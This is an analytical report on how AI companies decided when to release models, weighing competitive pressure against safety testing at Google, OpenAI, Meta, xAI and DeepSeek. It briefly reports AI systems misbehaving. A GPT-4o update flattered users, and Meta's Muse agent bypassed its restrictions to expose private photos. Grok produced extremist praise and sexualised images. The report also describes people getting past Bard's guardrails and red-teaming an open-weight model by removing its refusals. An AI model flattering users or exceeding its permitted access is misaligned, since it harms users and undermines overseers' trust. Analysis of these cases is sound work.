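Google had more warning before launching Bard than OpenAI had before launching ChatGPT. OpenAI's executives had no known safety report recommending a delay, and they expected a small audience. Google's leaders had a written evaluation that recommended against launching, thousands of employees had seen a plea to stop, and after ChatGPT nobody could expect a Google chatbot to go unnoticed.

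### What had changed since LaMDA

The technology had not changed enough to explain the reversal, since Bard still ran on a version of LaMDA when it opened. Pichai told The New York Times at the end of March that Google had taken "a souped-up Civic" and put it in a race with more powerful cars, and that it would soon move Bard to a stronger model, PaLM. If Google had been waiting for the technology to be ready, it would have made that change before the launch.

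The safeguards had probably improved somewhat. Google says that it raised LaMDA's scores for safety and accuracy over the years, and the senior leaders asked for stronger guardrails. Further training may have mattered too. In 2026 Pichai said that Google's internal models had not had enough training from human feedback, according to LatestLY's *Sundar Pichai Defends Google's AI Strategy, Says Product Safety Prioritised Over Speed*. But Google's own reviewers did not think the improvements were enough, and Fortune's *It’s time for Sundar Pichai to step up and be more clear* (2023) reported in April that a watchdog group had easily got round Bard's guardrails. That month Pichai told *60 Minutes* that nobody in the field had solved the problem of chatbots making things up, according to Fordyce and Murray's *CEO Sundar Pichai uses Google’s PR offensive to highlight Bard’s flaws* (2023).

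Gennai's remark about fairness scores is the most direct evidence that Google lowered the standard. She proposed the lower score in December, before anyone could have known how Bard would do in March, and gave speed as the reason. It is hard to explain why a model that had been too risky for selected researchers in 2021 was fit for the public in 2023, except that the competition had changed completely.

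There is a reasonable argument for lowering a standard in these circumstances. Once millions of people are using ChatGPT, withholding Bard protects them much less, because they can get bad advice about scuba diving elsewhere. A second chatbot still adds some harm, but less than the first. The public had also tolerated ChatGPT's mistakes, so Bard's were likely to damage Google's reputation less than executives had feared. Nemade, who had seen leadership reject Meena, thought the code red was bringing some positive changes.

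The argument works better for reputation than for safety. A rival's success changes the balance between reputational risk and commercial gain, and Google's decision to launch follows naturally from that. If the main concern had been that Bard would hurt its users, ChatGPT's presence would have justified accepting some ordinary mistakes, but hardly launching despite the reviewers' evaluation that Bard could cause harm. Google could have used the stronger model first, or kept Bard with its outside testers until the reviewers were satisfied. Either would have delayed the launch by a few months in a market where OpenAI and Microsoft were already ahead.

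The faster pace lasted beyond the launch. Later in 2023 The Information reported that legal reviews of new Bard features could start and finish within a day, and that the team prepared in a week what might once have taken a quarter. When Decoder interviewed Pichai in May for *Google’s Sundar Pichai talks Search, AI, and dancing with Microsoft* (2023), he had just announced generative AI features for nearly every Google product the interviewer could think of, which was the response Nadella had wanted.

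### Pichai's later account

In April 2026, Pichai said on the podcast Cheeky Pint that Google had in effect conceived ChatGPT's product first, as LaMDA, but that the internal version he saw was "a lot more toxic" than the one Google showed the public in 2022. PPC Land quotes him as saying that the company perhaps also had a higher bar for quality because of its years of measuring search results. The Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026) presents his remarks as a denial that Google had missed the rise of chatbots.

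Pichai's explanation accounts for the refusals fairly well. The 2020 blog post and the LaMDA paper, both from before ChatGPT, describe the same problems. But Pichai now emphasizes quality, while in December 2022 he and Dean told staff about the danger to Google's reputation. The two reasons overlap, since a toxic chatbot would have embarrassed the company, but quality is the more flattering one to remember. A higher standard also doesn't explain why Google released Bard while its own reviewers were saying it fell short.

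The Mainstream's *Sundar Pichai says Google built chatbot tech before ChatGPT but delayed launch* reports his suggestion that, without pressure from a rival, Google might have shipped its chatbot nine months later. If he was counting from ChatGPT's launch, that would have been around the end of August 2023, and competition brought Bard forward by about five months. That would have been ample time to move Bard to PaLM and answer the reviewers' objections.

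The poor start did Google little lasting commercial harm. Google later renamed Bard to Gemini, which had 900 million regular users by May 2026, more than twice as many as a year earlier, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Google is starting to win the AI race* (2026). Google's search business and its own chips would have given it a good chance of catching up even if it had launched Bard in August, so its recovery is weak evidence that Pichai needed to hurry. But he could not have known that in February 2023, when Google's share price was falling and Microsoft's chief executive was taunting him.

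## GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, launches timed against rivals

When Pichai promised the public a chatbot within weeks, he left Google's reviewers little room to object. An unannounced launch date can also constrain reviewers. In May 2024 OpenAI launched GPT-4o one day before Google's developer conference, after about a week of final safety tests. In December 2025 it launched GPT-5.2 ten days after Altman had declared an emergency over competition from Google. Between these launches, in July 2025, Altman postponed a model whose weights OpenAI was about to publish, saying it needed more safety tests.

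### How a fixed date changes a safety test

If a safety test is a condition of release, the company launches once the results are good enough, and it delays the launch if testing takes longer than planned. If the company has already fixed the launch day, testers get only the time left after training ends, so each day that training runs late shortens testing by a day.

A fixed date also means that an unfinished test doesn't delay the launch, as it would if the company required a result first. The launch goes ahead unless somebody has found a problem bad enough to stop it, and testers in a hurry are less likely to find one. Anyone who asks for more time has to justify cancelling an event that colleagues have spent weeks preparing.

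Companies still have good reasons to set launch dates, since they need to reserve computers and hire evaluators. They can keep a fixed date from compromising the tests by finishing the model early, or by having an older version ready to launch if the new one fails them. OpenAI prepared such a fallback for GPT-4o.

### GPT-4o and the week of tests

GPT-4o could work with speech and images as well as text. Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024), in *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI*, report that its launch date depended largely on Google. Their sources said OpenAI knew that Google would present new AI features on 14 May and tease a model with similar abilities, so it scheduled its own live demonstration for 13 May to draw attention away from Google. OpenAI denies this and says it sets release dates solely through its internal safety and readiness processes. The timing seems unlikely to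 be a coincidence, although OpenAI may have chosen that day from several on which the model would have been ready.

GPT-4o's launch was the first big trial of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI had published five months earlier. Three people familiar with the tests told The Washington Post, in a report that the Sun Journal reprinted, that some safety staff felt pressured to speed through the new procedure to meet a date set by OpenAI's leaders. They said the testers had compressed the evaluations into one week. One of Kahn and colleagues' sources said the tests took nine days, with people working 20 hours a day or more. The short testing period is the best-established part of the story, because a representative of OpenAI's preparedness team confirmed it while defending the process. He told the Post that the evaluations took one week, which he thought was enough, but conceded that the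 timing had been "squeezed".

OpenAI had also invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. One of the Post's sources complained that it had planned the party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch. The invitations show that nobody organising the launch expected the tests to delay it, but they are weak evidence of recklessness, because companies have to book parties in advance and many of the employees who objected to the rush expected GPT-4o to pass.

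The representative described more preparation than the critics did. In April, when he saw how tight the schedule would be, he and OpenAI's leaders, including Murati, agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that his team had already tested. The team rehearsed for several weeks and had human evaluators standing by in different cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The team also warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to study the results.

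This was a sensible way to keep the date, because a bad result would still have changed what the public received. But it depended on the tests producing a result in time. Kahn and colleagues report that OpenAI had not entirely finished or verified its safety testing by 13 May, and launched based on the safety team's preliminary view that the model was safe. According to one of their sources, the safety teams had pleaded with Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed launches for them before, over the commercial teams' objections, but this time she said the date could not change.

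OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though she acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. She said OpenAI had tested the model extensively, inside and outside the company, and had at first held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* partly supports her account. More than 100 outside red-teamers, speaking 45 languages between them, tested successive versions of the model from early March. The card also says that OpenAI ran the framework's evaluations throughout training and did a final sweep before launch, which was probably the testing done in the hurried week. However, the outside red-teaming continued until late June, about six weeks after the launch. Some of it may have concerned the features OpenAI was still withholding.

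Two former employees became the best-known critics of OpenAI's safety work that spring, but neither gave a first-hand account of the rush to launch GPT-4o. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on the control of far more advanced AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", but he was describing the company's culture in general. William Saunders, a research engineer, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. He had left in February, before the GPT-4o tests, so his remark suggests that the pattern began before this launch.

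### The disputed persuasion rating

Under its framework at the time, OpenAI rated each model low, medium, high or critical in several kinds of danger and took the worst rating as the overall one. It had said it would not release a model rated high or critical in any of them. One was persuasion, the ability to change people's views or get them to act, which someone could use to spread a conspiracy theory or influence an election. OpenAI writes that the Safety Advisory Group recommended "borderline medium" for persuasion and low for everything else, so GPT-4o's overall rating was medium.

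According to one of Kahn and colleagues' sources, a safety researcher found after the launch that GPT-4o seemed to exceed the threshold, and told colleagues that its persuasion rating might really be high. If the researcher was right, OpenAI had released a model that it should have withheld under its own rules. OpenAI replied that the higher ratings came from a flaw in the later tests' method, and that hundreds of millions of people had used the model safely.

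Both sides therefore agree that some later tests gave a higher rating and disagree only about whether those tests were sound. Outsiders would need to see the tests to decide. The safe use that OpenAI cites is weak evidence about this danger, because a slightly too persuasive model would leave few visible traces. A longer testing period might have revealed the disagreement before 13 May, while OpenAI could still have launched the fallback version.

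In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers covered by its Preparedness Framework, so a new model can no longer fail the framework's tests on that ground. Fortune (2025) reports that some critics singled out the change. There is no evidence that the dispute over GPT-4o was the reason for it.

The preparedness team's representative said that after GPT-4o "we said, 'Let's not do it again,'" and Held promised more time for future tests. But Kahn and colleagues found a similar conflict in September 2024 over o1, a model with much better reasoning. Many teams under Murati were convinced that it wasn't ready, and some staff also thought it wasn't safe enough. A single unnamed source said that Altman pushed for a launch almost immediately after training, largely to show investors in a funding round of up to $7 billion that OpenAI was still ahead. None of the reports about GPT-4o attributes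 the hurry to him personally. Staff were still working to make o1's answers more helpful and safer after the launch, although they would normally have finished by then. Two members of the board's safety committee, Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, replied that the release had demonstrated rigorous evaluations. Complaints of this kind continued into 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that executives ignored two employees' security warnings to keep to release dates.

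### The code red

In November 2025 Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which outperformed OpenAI's models on several benchmarks. Google's chatbot had also grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October. On 1 December Altman sent employees a memo declaring a "code red", the same term Google had used about ChatGPT three years earlier (Fortune, 2025). The Wall Street Journal saw the memo, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) confirmed it through separate sources.

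Code red was the highest of OpenAI's three levels of urgency, and ChatGPT had already been at the second, code orange. According to Jacobs, in *Sam Altman orders "code red" for ChatGPT*, Altman wanted the chatbot to be faster, more reliable, better tailored to each user and able to answer more kinds of questions. He encouraged temporary transfers to the ChatGPT effort and set up a daily call for the people leading it. To free people for this work, he postponed work on advertising, health and shopping agents, and a personal assistant called Pulse. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, add that he wanted to pause side projects such as the video generator Sora for eight weeks.

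The code red therefore slowed more products than it sped up. OpenAI is not reported to have taken people away from safety testing, and it delayed at least one product with obvious risks, the health agent. The concern is about GPT-5.2. According to the memo, it was due the following week, and Altman said it was ahead of Gemini 3 in tests. OpenAI released it on 11 December, less than a month after GPT-5.1.

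Accounts differ on whether competition brought the launch forward. TechRadar's *OpenAI races Gemini 3 to the top with GPT‑5.2 drop this week* reports that, according to sources close to OpenAI's plans, the company had scheduled GPT-5.2 for later in December and moved it up in direct response to Gemini 3. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, denied this on launch day, saying that the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular" (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). Other executives told reporters much the same, and Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025) reports that they said they had worked on the model for "many months".

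Business customers such as Notion and Zoom had been trying GPT-5.2 for several weeks, which is good evidence that the model existed before the memo and that OpenAI didn't build it in a panic. OpenAI could still have moved the launch from late December to the 11th. If it did, it had probably done so by the time Altman declared the emergency, because on 1 December he already expected the model the following week. Gemini 3 could still have prompted the change, since it had come out about two weeks before the memo.

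### What the staff wanted time for

According to Garner's commentary *When Speed Beats Perfection*, some employees argued that GPT-5.2 needed more time, but the company overruled them. The commentary does not identify the employees or who overruled them. Garner writes that they wanted the model to have "more time in the oven", which sounds like a complaint about quality. He reports no dangerous test result and no safety team asking for a delay, both of which appear in the accounts of GPT-4o.

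Complaints after the launch also suggest a quality problem. Users said GPT-5.2 wrote flatly, and in January 2026 Altman told them, "I think we just screwed that up." But Geo News' *Sam Altman admits performance decline in GPT-5.2* (2026) reports that he blamed a deliberate choice to concentrate on reasoning and coding, so the weak writing doesn't show that a few more weeks would have helped. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* says the company's safety approach was largely the same as for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Reusing safeguards is reasonable for a model that resembles its predecessors, and it also makes a quick launch easier.

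A better reason for concern was Altman's instruction in the memo to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", which include the one-click ratings that people give its answers. Training on such ratings makes a model more popular, partly because people like to hear that they are right. Schechner and colleagues report that OpenAI's earlier reliance on these ratings had helped make GPT-4o so flattering that critics accused it of worsening some users' mental illness. That reliance had also produced what one person who worked on the model called a "wow" increase in daily use.

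OpenAI had already withdrawn one version of GPT-4o for this reason. On 25 April 2025 it released an update that flattered users excessively, and it rolled the update back three days later, according to FXStreet's *OpenAI ignored experts when it released overly agreeable ChatGPT* (2025). OpenAI explained that it had launched the update because its automated evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had been uneasy about the model's tone and style, but nobody had explicitly flagged flattery in the hands-on tests.

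According to Schechner and colleagues, by December Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of user ratings and could now benefit from the ratings. Platformer reported that making the chatbot less flattering had also reduced the time people spent with it, so OpenAI had spent much of the second half of 2025 trying to win that time back without repeating the harm. Simo said GPT-5.2 was better on "pretty much every dimension of safety", including self-harm and emotional reliance. The same day, the estate of a murdered woman sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had fed the delusions of the son who killed her. The lawsuit concerned an older model, but it shows that tests of GPT-5.2 needed to cover how people behave after weeks of conversation, which a company can hardly measure in the last few days before a launch.

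### The open-weight model that Altman postponed

Five months before the code red, Altman had delayed the launch of OpenAI's first open-weight language model since GPT-2. He first put it off in June 2025 until later in the summer, saying that the research team had done something unexpected that was worth the wait. On 11 July, days before the new launch date, he announced on X that OpenAI needed time for "additional safety tests" and a review of high-risk areas, and that he didn't know how long this would take. He explained that once weights are out, "they can't be pulled back".

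His worry had a precedent. After Stable Diffusion 1.5 came out, people discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material. The official version eventually disappeared, but copies still circulate, as Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* points out.

An ordinary safety test shows how a model behaves with its refusals in place. With open weights, the company also needs to know what the model could do if a skilled criminal retrained it. OpenAI's researchers therefore trained the model to stop refusing, then used reinforcement learning to make it as capable as they could in two dangerous fields. They gave it a web browser for biology and had it practise on hacking challenges for cybersecurity. Even these versions did worse than o3, which OpenAI already offered through its own servers and rated below High in both fields. They did slightly better than existing open models on some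 biology tests. Outside experts reviewed the method, and the Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach the High level.

OpenAI published the weights in two sizes, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August, about three weeks after the date Altman had abandoned. The tests closely match his explanation, since they measured the danger that the company could not correct later. But OpenAI did not say how many of them it began after 11 July, and some may already have been under way. One of the main safeguards certainly predated the delay, because OpenAI had removed hazardous biological and chemical material from the pretraining text, which cannot be done once pretraining is over.

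Some observers suspected a commercial motive. On the same day as Altman's post, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published Kimi K2, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters that was very good at coding. These observers thought OpenAI had seen Kimi K2 and wanted to improve its own model before anyone compared the two. Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, gave this some support when he wrote that the model's capabilities were already phenomenal but that the company wanted to be proud of it "along every axis", which covers more than safety.

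The timing is weaker evidence than it seems that Kimi K2 prompted the July delay. Altman had at most about a day to react to Kimi K2, unless he had heard about it beforehand. Three weeks was also far too short to train a larger model, and the one OpenAI released had about an eighth of Kimi K2's parameters. OpenAI could have used the time to train its existing model further. But it had already postponed that model once without giving a safety reason, so a second delay for polish would not have been surprising. Safety was probably a real reason for the July delay, but it may not have been the only one.

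Kimi K2 could even have made OpenAI's safety case easier. OpenAI compared the danger of its own weights with that of open models already available, and each strong open model a rival releases makes that test easier to pass.

### The three decisions compared

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 13 May 2024 | 11 December 2025 | 5 August 2025, after a delay of about three weeks |
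| Rival's move | Google's conference the next day | Gemini 3, released in November | Kimi K2, published the day Altman announced the delay |
| Effect on testing | Final tests squeezed into about a week | No known safety test cut short | More time for tests |
| Could OpenAI withdraw it? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Evidence that Altman decided | Indirect | Strong for the code red, weak for the launch date | His own announcement |

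A company loses less by launching a model early if it can fix the model afterward, and it has more to gain when a rival makes an announcement. Altman could therefore have hurried GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 and delayed the open-weight model without changing his view of safety. A company also has a commercial reason to delay an open model, because it can quietly improve a disappointing chatbot but can't replace the copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

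OpenAI's power to withdraw a model was also less useful than it appears in the table. It reversed the flattering update in three days, but only had to return to a slightly older GPT-4o. When it tried to retire GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users protested that it restored access for paying customers within days. Withdrawing a model also could not undo harm that users had already suffered. To justify shorter tests on the grounds that it could fix problems later, OpenAI needed to be reasonably sure it would notice them, and in April 2025 it had misread its own testers' warnings.

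The three-week delay of the open-weight model also cost OpenAI little revenue, because people could run the model on their own machines without paying the company. ChatGPT was OpenAI's main business, and in December 2025 it was losing ground to Google. Altman has not publicly postponed a ChatGPT launch for safety under that kind of pressure in any of these cases, so the July delay is weak evidence of what he would do if waiting meant losing substantial revenue.

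It is also the decision in which Altman's own part is best documented, and the one that reflects best on him. He announced it under his own name, although he wrote "we" and did not say who had asked for the extra tests. Murati's refusal to move the GPT-4o date suggests that someone at her level or above had set it. Altman was the obvious person, but the published accounts refer only to OpenAI's "leaders". In a memo about the company's priorities, he wrote that he expected GPT-5.2 within days. The memo doesn't show whether he chose the date or heard the employees' objections before the company overruled them.

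## Release decisions by the founders of Meta, xAI and DeepSeek

Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Liang Wenfeng founded the companies they run and still control them, so few people inside could block a release they wanted. Zuckerberg has about 61% of the votes at Meta, according to *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* (Goldman, 2024). The evidence of each man's own part in release decisions varies a lot. Most of the delays at Meta and DeepSeek were quality delays, in which a company holds a model back because it isn't good enough, rather than safety delays, in which a company waits because the model might do harm.

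### Zuckerberg and Llama's weights

Meta's early chatbots went badly. BlenderBot, released in August 2022, told a user that Zuckerberg was "creepy". Galactica, a model for scientific writing, came out two weeks before ChatGPT and cited papers that didn't exist. Meta took down Galactica's public demonstration after three days.

In January 2023, Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, warned Zuckerberg over lunch that the company had to match OpenAI. A person familiar with the conversation told The New York Times (2023) that Zuckerberg approached LeCun at dinner and agreed with him. Researchers in Paris already had a language model, named Genesis, that they wanted to publish. Meta's legal and policy teams objected, reminding Zuckerberg of years of criticism over hate speech and misinformation on Facebook. Jennifer Newstead, the chief legal officer, told him that an open approach could attract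 regulators who were already watching the company. Late that month, Zuckerberg told executives that he would reorganise parts of Meta around AI, and he wanted a project released quickly.

Meta renamed the model LLaMA and gave it to about 4,000 outside researchers in February, for non-commercial use only. Meta limited access because of the reaction to Galactica; LeCun wrote that the last time Meta had made a language model available to everyone, people "threw vitriol at our face". Soon after the release, someone posted LLaMA on the message board 4chan, and it kept spreading despite Meta's takedown requests. Researchers at Stanford showed that the model easily produced racist text, and two US senators wrote to Zuckerberg about the risk of fraud and malware.

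The leak turned a limited release into an open one. Meta's leaders had expected complaints, but the demand surprised them. Businesses wanted a model they could run and retrain on their own machines, and many wrote to Zuckerberg directly. He and other executives then argued in weekly calls about whether to release the next version openly. LeCun and Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's AI research laboratory, were in favour. Other executives asked how Meta could charge for something it had given away, and what would happen if someone used the model for hacking.

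Meta published the weights of Llama 2 on 18 July 2023. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran the product team, recalled that Zuckerberg had consulted people on every side. LeCun told Goldman that Zuckerberg then made the decision himself, saying, "Okay, we're just going to do it." LeCun had argued for releasing the weights, but his is a rare first-hand account of who made the final decision.

On the day Meta released Llama 2, Zuckerberg wrote that openness would speed up progress by letting more developers build. In July 2024 he gave a more commercial reason. Apple and Google control the app stores through which people reach Facebook and Instagram, and he did not want to depend on a competitor's closed system again. Meta also had less revenue to lose by publishing its models than OpenAI would, because Meta earns its money from advertising and OpenAI sells access to its models. Llama 2's licence restricted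 use by companies with more than 700 million monthly users, which mainly affected Meta's largest competitors.

Zuckerberg also argued that open models were safer than closed ones. Dustin Moskovitz, his Facebook co-founder, thought it wrong to "keep releasing ever more powerful versions", though he did not object to open models as such. In November 2024 Reuters reported that China's army had built military applications on an early Llama model. When Meta published Llama 2, a release it couldn't reverse, it had only about five months of experience with a weaker model in circulation.

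### Behemoth and the turn to closed models

Zuckerberg's commercial case for open weights depended on Meta not needing to sell its models, and on the models being good enough for developers to build on. In April 2025 Meta published two smaller Llama 4 models, which disappointed many developers. They had scored well on a popular leaderboard, but Zuckerberg acknowledged that Meta had submitted a version tuned for it. LeCun later said that the team had manipulated some benchmark results. Windows Central reports that he also blamed the models' poor reception on Zuckerberg's pressure to move too fast, and said that Zuckerberg "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved". LeCun had left Meta by then and was openly critical of its new AI leadership.

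Meta never released Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model. It had planned to do so in April 2025, at its first AI conference for developers, then moved the internal target to June and later to the autumn or beyond. According to Dow Jones' *Meta Is Delaying the Rollout of Its Flagship AI Model* (2025), engineers were struggling to improve the model significantly, and staff doubted that it was enough of an advance to justify a release. Some also worried that it wouldn't live up to Meta's public claims about it. Nusca adds in *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (2025) that Meta could still have released a more limited version sooner.

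BusinessGhana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness* relays a New York Times report from that July with the same explanation. Meta had finished training Behemoth but held it back because its results were underwhelming, and testing stopped when Zuckerberg set up a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. None of these reports mentions a dangerous ability or a failed safety test, or says whether Zuckerberg ordered the delay, though he almost certainly knew about it.

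That same month, in his letter *Personal Superintelligence*, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" because very powerful AI would raise new safety concerns. Reports about Behemoth point to the model's performance, rather than safety, as the reason its weights stayed private. A Meta spokesperson said at the time that the company's position on open models had not changed.

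By the end of 2025, Meta was moving away from open-source models, and Zuckerberg was closely involved. Bloomberg's *Inside Meta’s Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025) reports that he was taking part in day-to-day AI work and steering the company towards a model that customers would pay for. People familiar with the matter told Newsio (2025) that Llama 4's failure was a major reason for the change. Meta delayed the new model, codenamed Avocado, from March 2026 to at least May. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the delay was because Avocado performed somewhere between Google's Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3. The Decoder's *Meta delays its next AI model Avocado after internal tests show it* reports that it trailed the best models in reasoning, programming and writing. Meta's leaders discussed temporarily licensing Gemini.

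On 8 April Meta released Muse Spark, a closed model, and said it hoped to open later versions, according to Fortune (2026). If Muse Spark is the public name for Avocado, as the timing suggests, the model came out about a month before the earliest date in those reports. Reports of a delay based on unnamed sources may be right about a company's plan but wrong about the release date.

Four months later, in August, Meta partly reversed itself. It published the weights of a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, and promised to release those of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports. Meta had trained Glimmer on Muse Spark's answers, a method called distillation. Zuckerberg now stressed competition from China and the danger of one organisation having too much control over AI. Fortune (2026) suggests that Meta also wanted to recover momentum, reassure investors and gain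 a political argument that its closed rivals lacked.

Meta published weights when it was catching up and had no model to sell, closed its models when it hoped to charge for one, and began opening them again after the closed model failed to overtake its rivals. Safety may have influenced which weights Meta kept private, but it doesn't explain this sequence well.

### The delayed Muse agent

On 15 September 2026 Zuckerberg wrote on X that Meta had "delayed shipping Muse for several months to focus on safety and security". Muse is a personal agent built on Meta's models that can send emails, book travel and buy things for its user. Some news reports, including ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), mistook it for an AI model. Meta released two models, Muse Spark in April and Muse Glimmer in August, while the agent was delayed.

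Vishal Shah, Meta's vice president of AI products, had already given the same explanation when the agent launched on 8 September. He told Paul, a Reuters reporter, that Meta had delayed the release in April to make Muse more secure, and the extra work had let it reach "the minimum bar". Amodei didn't publish his call for AI companies to slow down until 12 September, so Meta didn't invent this explanation in response. But no known statement from April gives the reason for the delay.

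Meta released Muse with several security measures. Each user's agent runs on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer in Meta's cloud, with a browser the user can watch. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes a separate system called Sentinel, which stands between the agent and the internet. When Muse proposes an action, Sentinel allows it, blocks it or asks the user. Users can give the agent read-only access to a service or permission for a single task. Meta's executives said that asking about every step would be less safe than it sounds, because people start approving requests without reading them. In *Introducing Muse* (2026), Meta says it built the agent from the ground up to be safe and private.

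Employees still reported serious flaws in the agent during launch week, despite the delay, according to internal posts that Paul saw. After one user asked it to identify toys in pictures from a child's birthday party, it got around its restrictions and exposed the user's private iCloud photos. The chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, kept getting logged out. Another employee asked the agent to watch for tickets, but it stopped checking after about 15 minutes. Muse was evidently also still unpolished as a product, so Meta may have spent some of the extra months on ordinary repairs.

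Zuckerberg used the delay to argue that the industry doesn't need to slow down together. "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would," he wrote of the delay in the post, which ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that every lab has the responsibility and the incentive to move at a pace that lets it train its models safely. He expects labs that neglect alignment to fall behind, because people won't use agents that disobey them and companies face liability for harm. He also recommended outside evaluators and said that Meta had committed most of its computing power to serving people rather than "racing towards recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that builds better AI.

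The argument is strongest for harm to the customer. Somebody whose photos leak will stop using Muse, and Meta had good reason to prevent that before launch. The market gives much less protection to other people whom a customer's agent harms. A customer may be satisfied with an agent that pesters strangers or helps break into a company, and the victims may never learn which company's model was responsible. Liability helps only after the harm, and only if the victims can prove it. Meta had these incentives all year, yet Paul reports that its major technical and security incidents rose 40% from the year before as employees used AI for more coding and agents caused problems.

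We can also learn little from Muse about what Meta would do with a model ahead of its rivals'. The agent was a single product from a company trying to catch up, and Meta kept training models while it worked on security. Those who wanted a slowdown in September were worried about training more capable models, where a company that waits can lose its lead. Zuckerberg's role in the delay is also unclear. Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad para avanzar al ritmo* (2026) presents it as the firm's decision, and he wrote "we".

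### Musk and Grok's limits

Musk has warned about the dangers of AI for more than a decade and in March 2023 signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause. His company, xAI, launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. Musk had announced on X in late June that it would come just after 4 July, and he presented it in a livestream.

The day before Grok 4's launch, the Grok account on X, Musk's social network, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed new instructions not to be afraid of offending people, rather than the underlying model. In May, after Grok kept turning conversations to "white genocide" in South Africa, xAI had blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and promised additional checks on such edits, Nusca reports. The two failures suggest that xAI had trouble controlling changes to a chatbot the public was already using, but they didn't delay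 Grok 4.

xAI published no system card with the launch. Boaz Barak of OpenAI and Samuel Marks of Anthropic criticised this publicly, and Marks called it reckless. Both worked for competitors, but anyone could check that the document was missing. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. xAI published a model card with some results on 20 August, six weeks after the launch. A late report tells outsiders what the company found, but they can no longer use it to object before people get the model.

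Musk's announcement is good evidence that he supported the launch date, but not that he saw the test results or decided to launch without a system card. The missing system card also doesn't prove that xAI skipped the tests.

Further evidence of Musk's attitude to Grok's restrictions comes from an unnamed source. From late December 2025, users on X asked Grok to undress people in photographs, and it posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk's company X had once sued, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

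CNN reported in January 2026 that Musk had long been unhappy about what he saw as over-censoring. A source with knowledge of the situation at xAI told CNN that, in the weeks before the scandal, Musk had told staff at a meeting that he was unhappy with the restrictions on Grok's image generator. Three members of xAI's small safety team announced their departures around the same time. CNN did not establish that they left because of the meeting, or that Musk ordered anyone to remove a particular filter.

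xAI answered reporters' requests for comment with an automatic reply, "Legacy Media Lies". Musk wrote that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. He also said he knew of no naked images of minors that Grok had generated, but many of the complaints concerned images of children and women in underwear or bikinis, which his denial did not cover. xAI first limited image generation on X to paying users. In mid-January, X announced it had blocked Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing.

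The CNN report is believable because Musk had often said publicly that he wanted a chatbot with fewer restrictions than its rivals. If it is accurate, he was pushing for looser safeguards shortly before they failed. A chief executive can weaken a released model's safeguards without a new launch, which is when staff would expect a review.

### Liang and DeepSeek's R2

DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, in January 2025. It performed close to OpenAI's best available model, and DeepSeek said it had trained the model R1 was built on for a small fraction of what American companies were spending. The news helped wipe almost $600 billion off Nvidia's market value in one day. Reuters reported in February that DeepSeek had planned to release a successor, R2, in early May but wanted it out sooner.

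DeepSeek had not released R2 by the end of May. In June The Information reported, citing two people familiar with the situation, that Liang was not satisfied with the model's performance. Engineers were still refining it and needed his approval to release it. If that is right, Liang himself held R2 back because he thought it wasn't good enough.

In August the Financial Times gave a fuller explanation, reporting that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train R2 on them but kept running into technical problems, even after Huawei sent engineers to help. DeepSeek then went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's to run the model. Labelling the training data also took longer than expected. The newspaper, too, reported that Liang was dissatisfied and wanted to spend more time on a model that would keep DeepSeek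 in the lead.

The two reports are consistent, since trouble with the chips would slow training and leave Liang with a weaker model than he wanted in May. However, their sources are unnamed and Liang almost never speaks to the press, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay came from his standards rather than the hardware. Neither report mentions a safety concern. DeepSeek kept releasing other open-weight models in the meantime, including an update of R1 in May.

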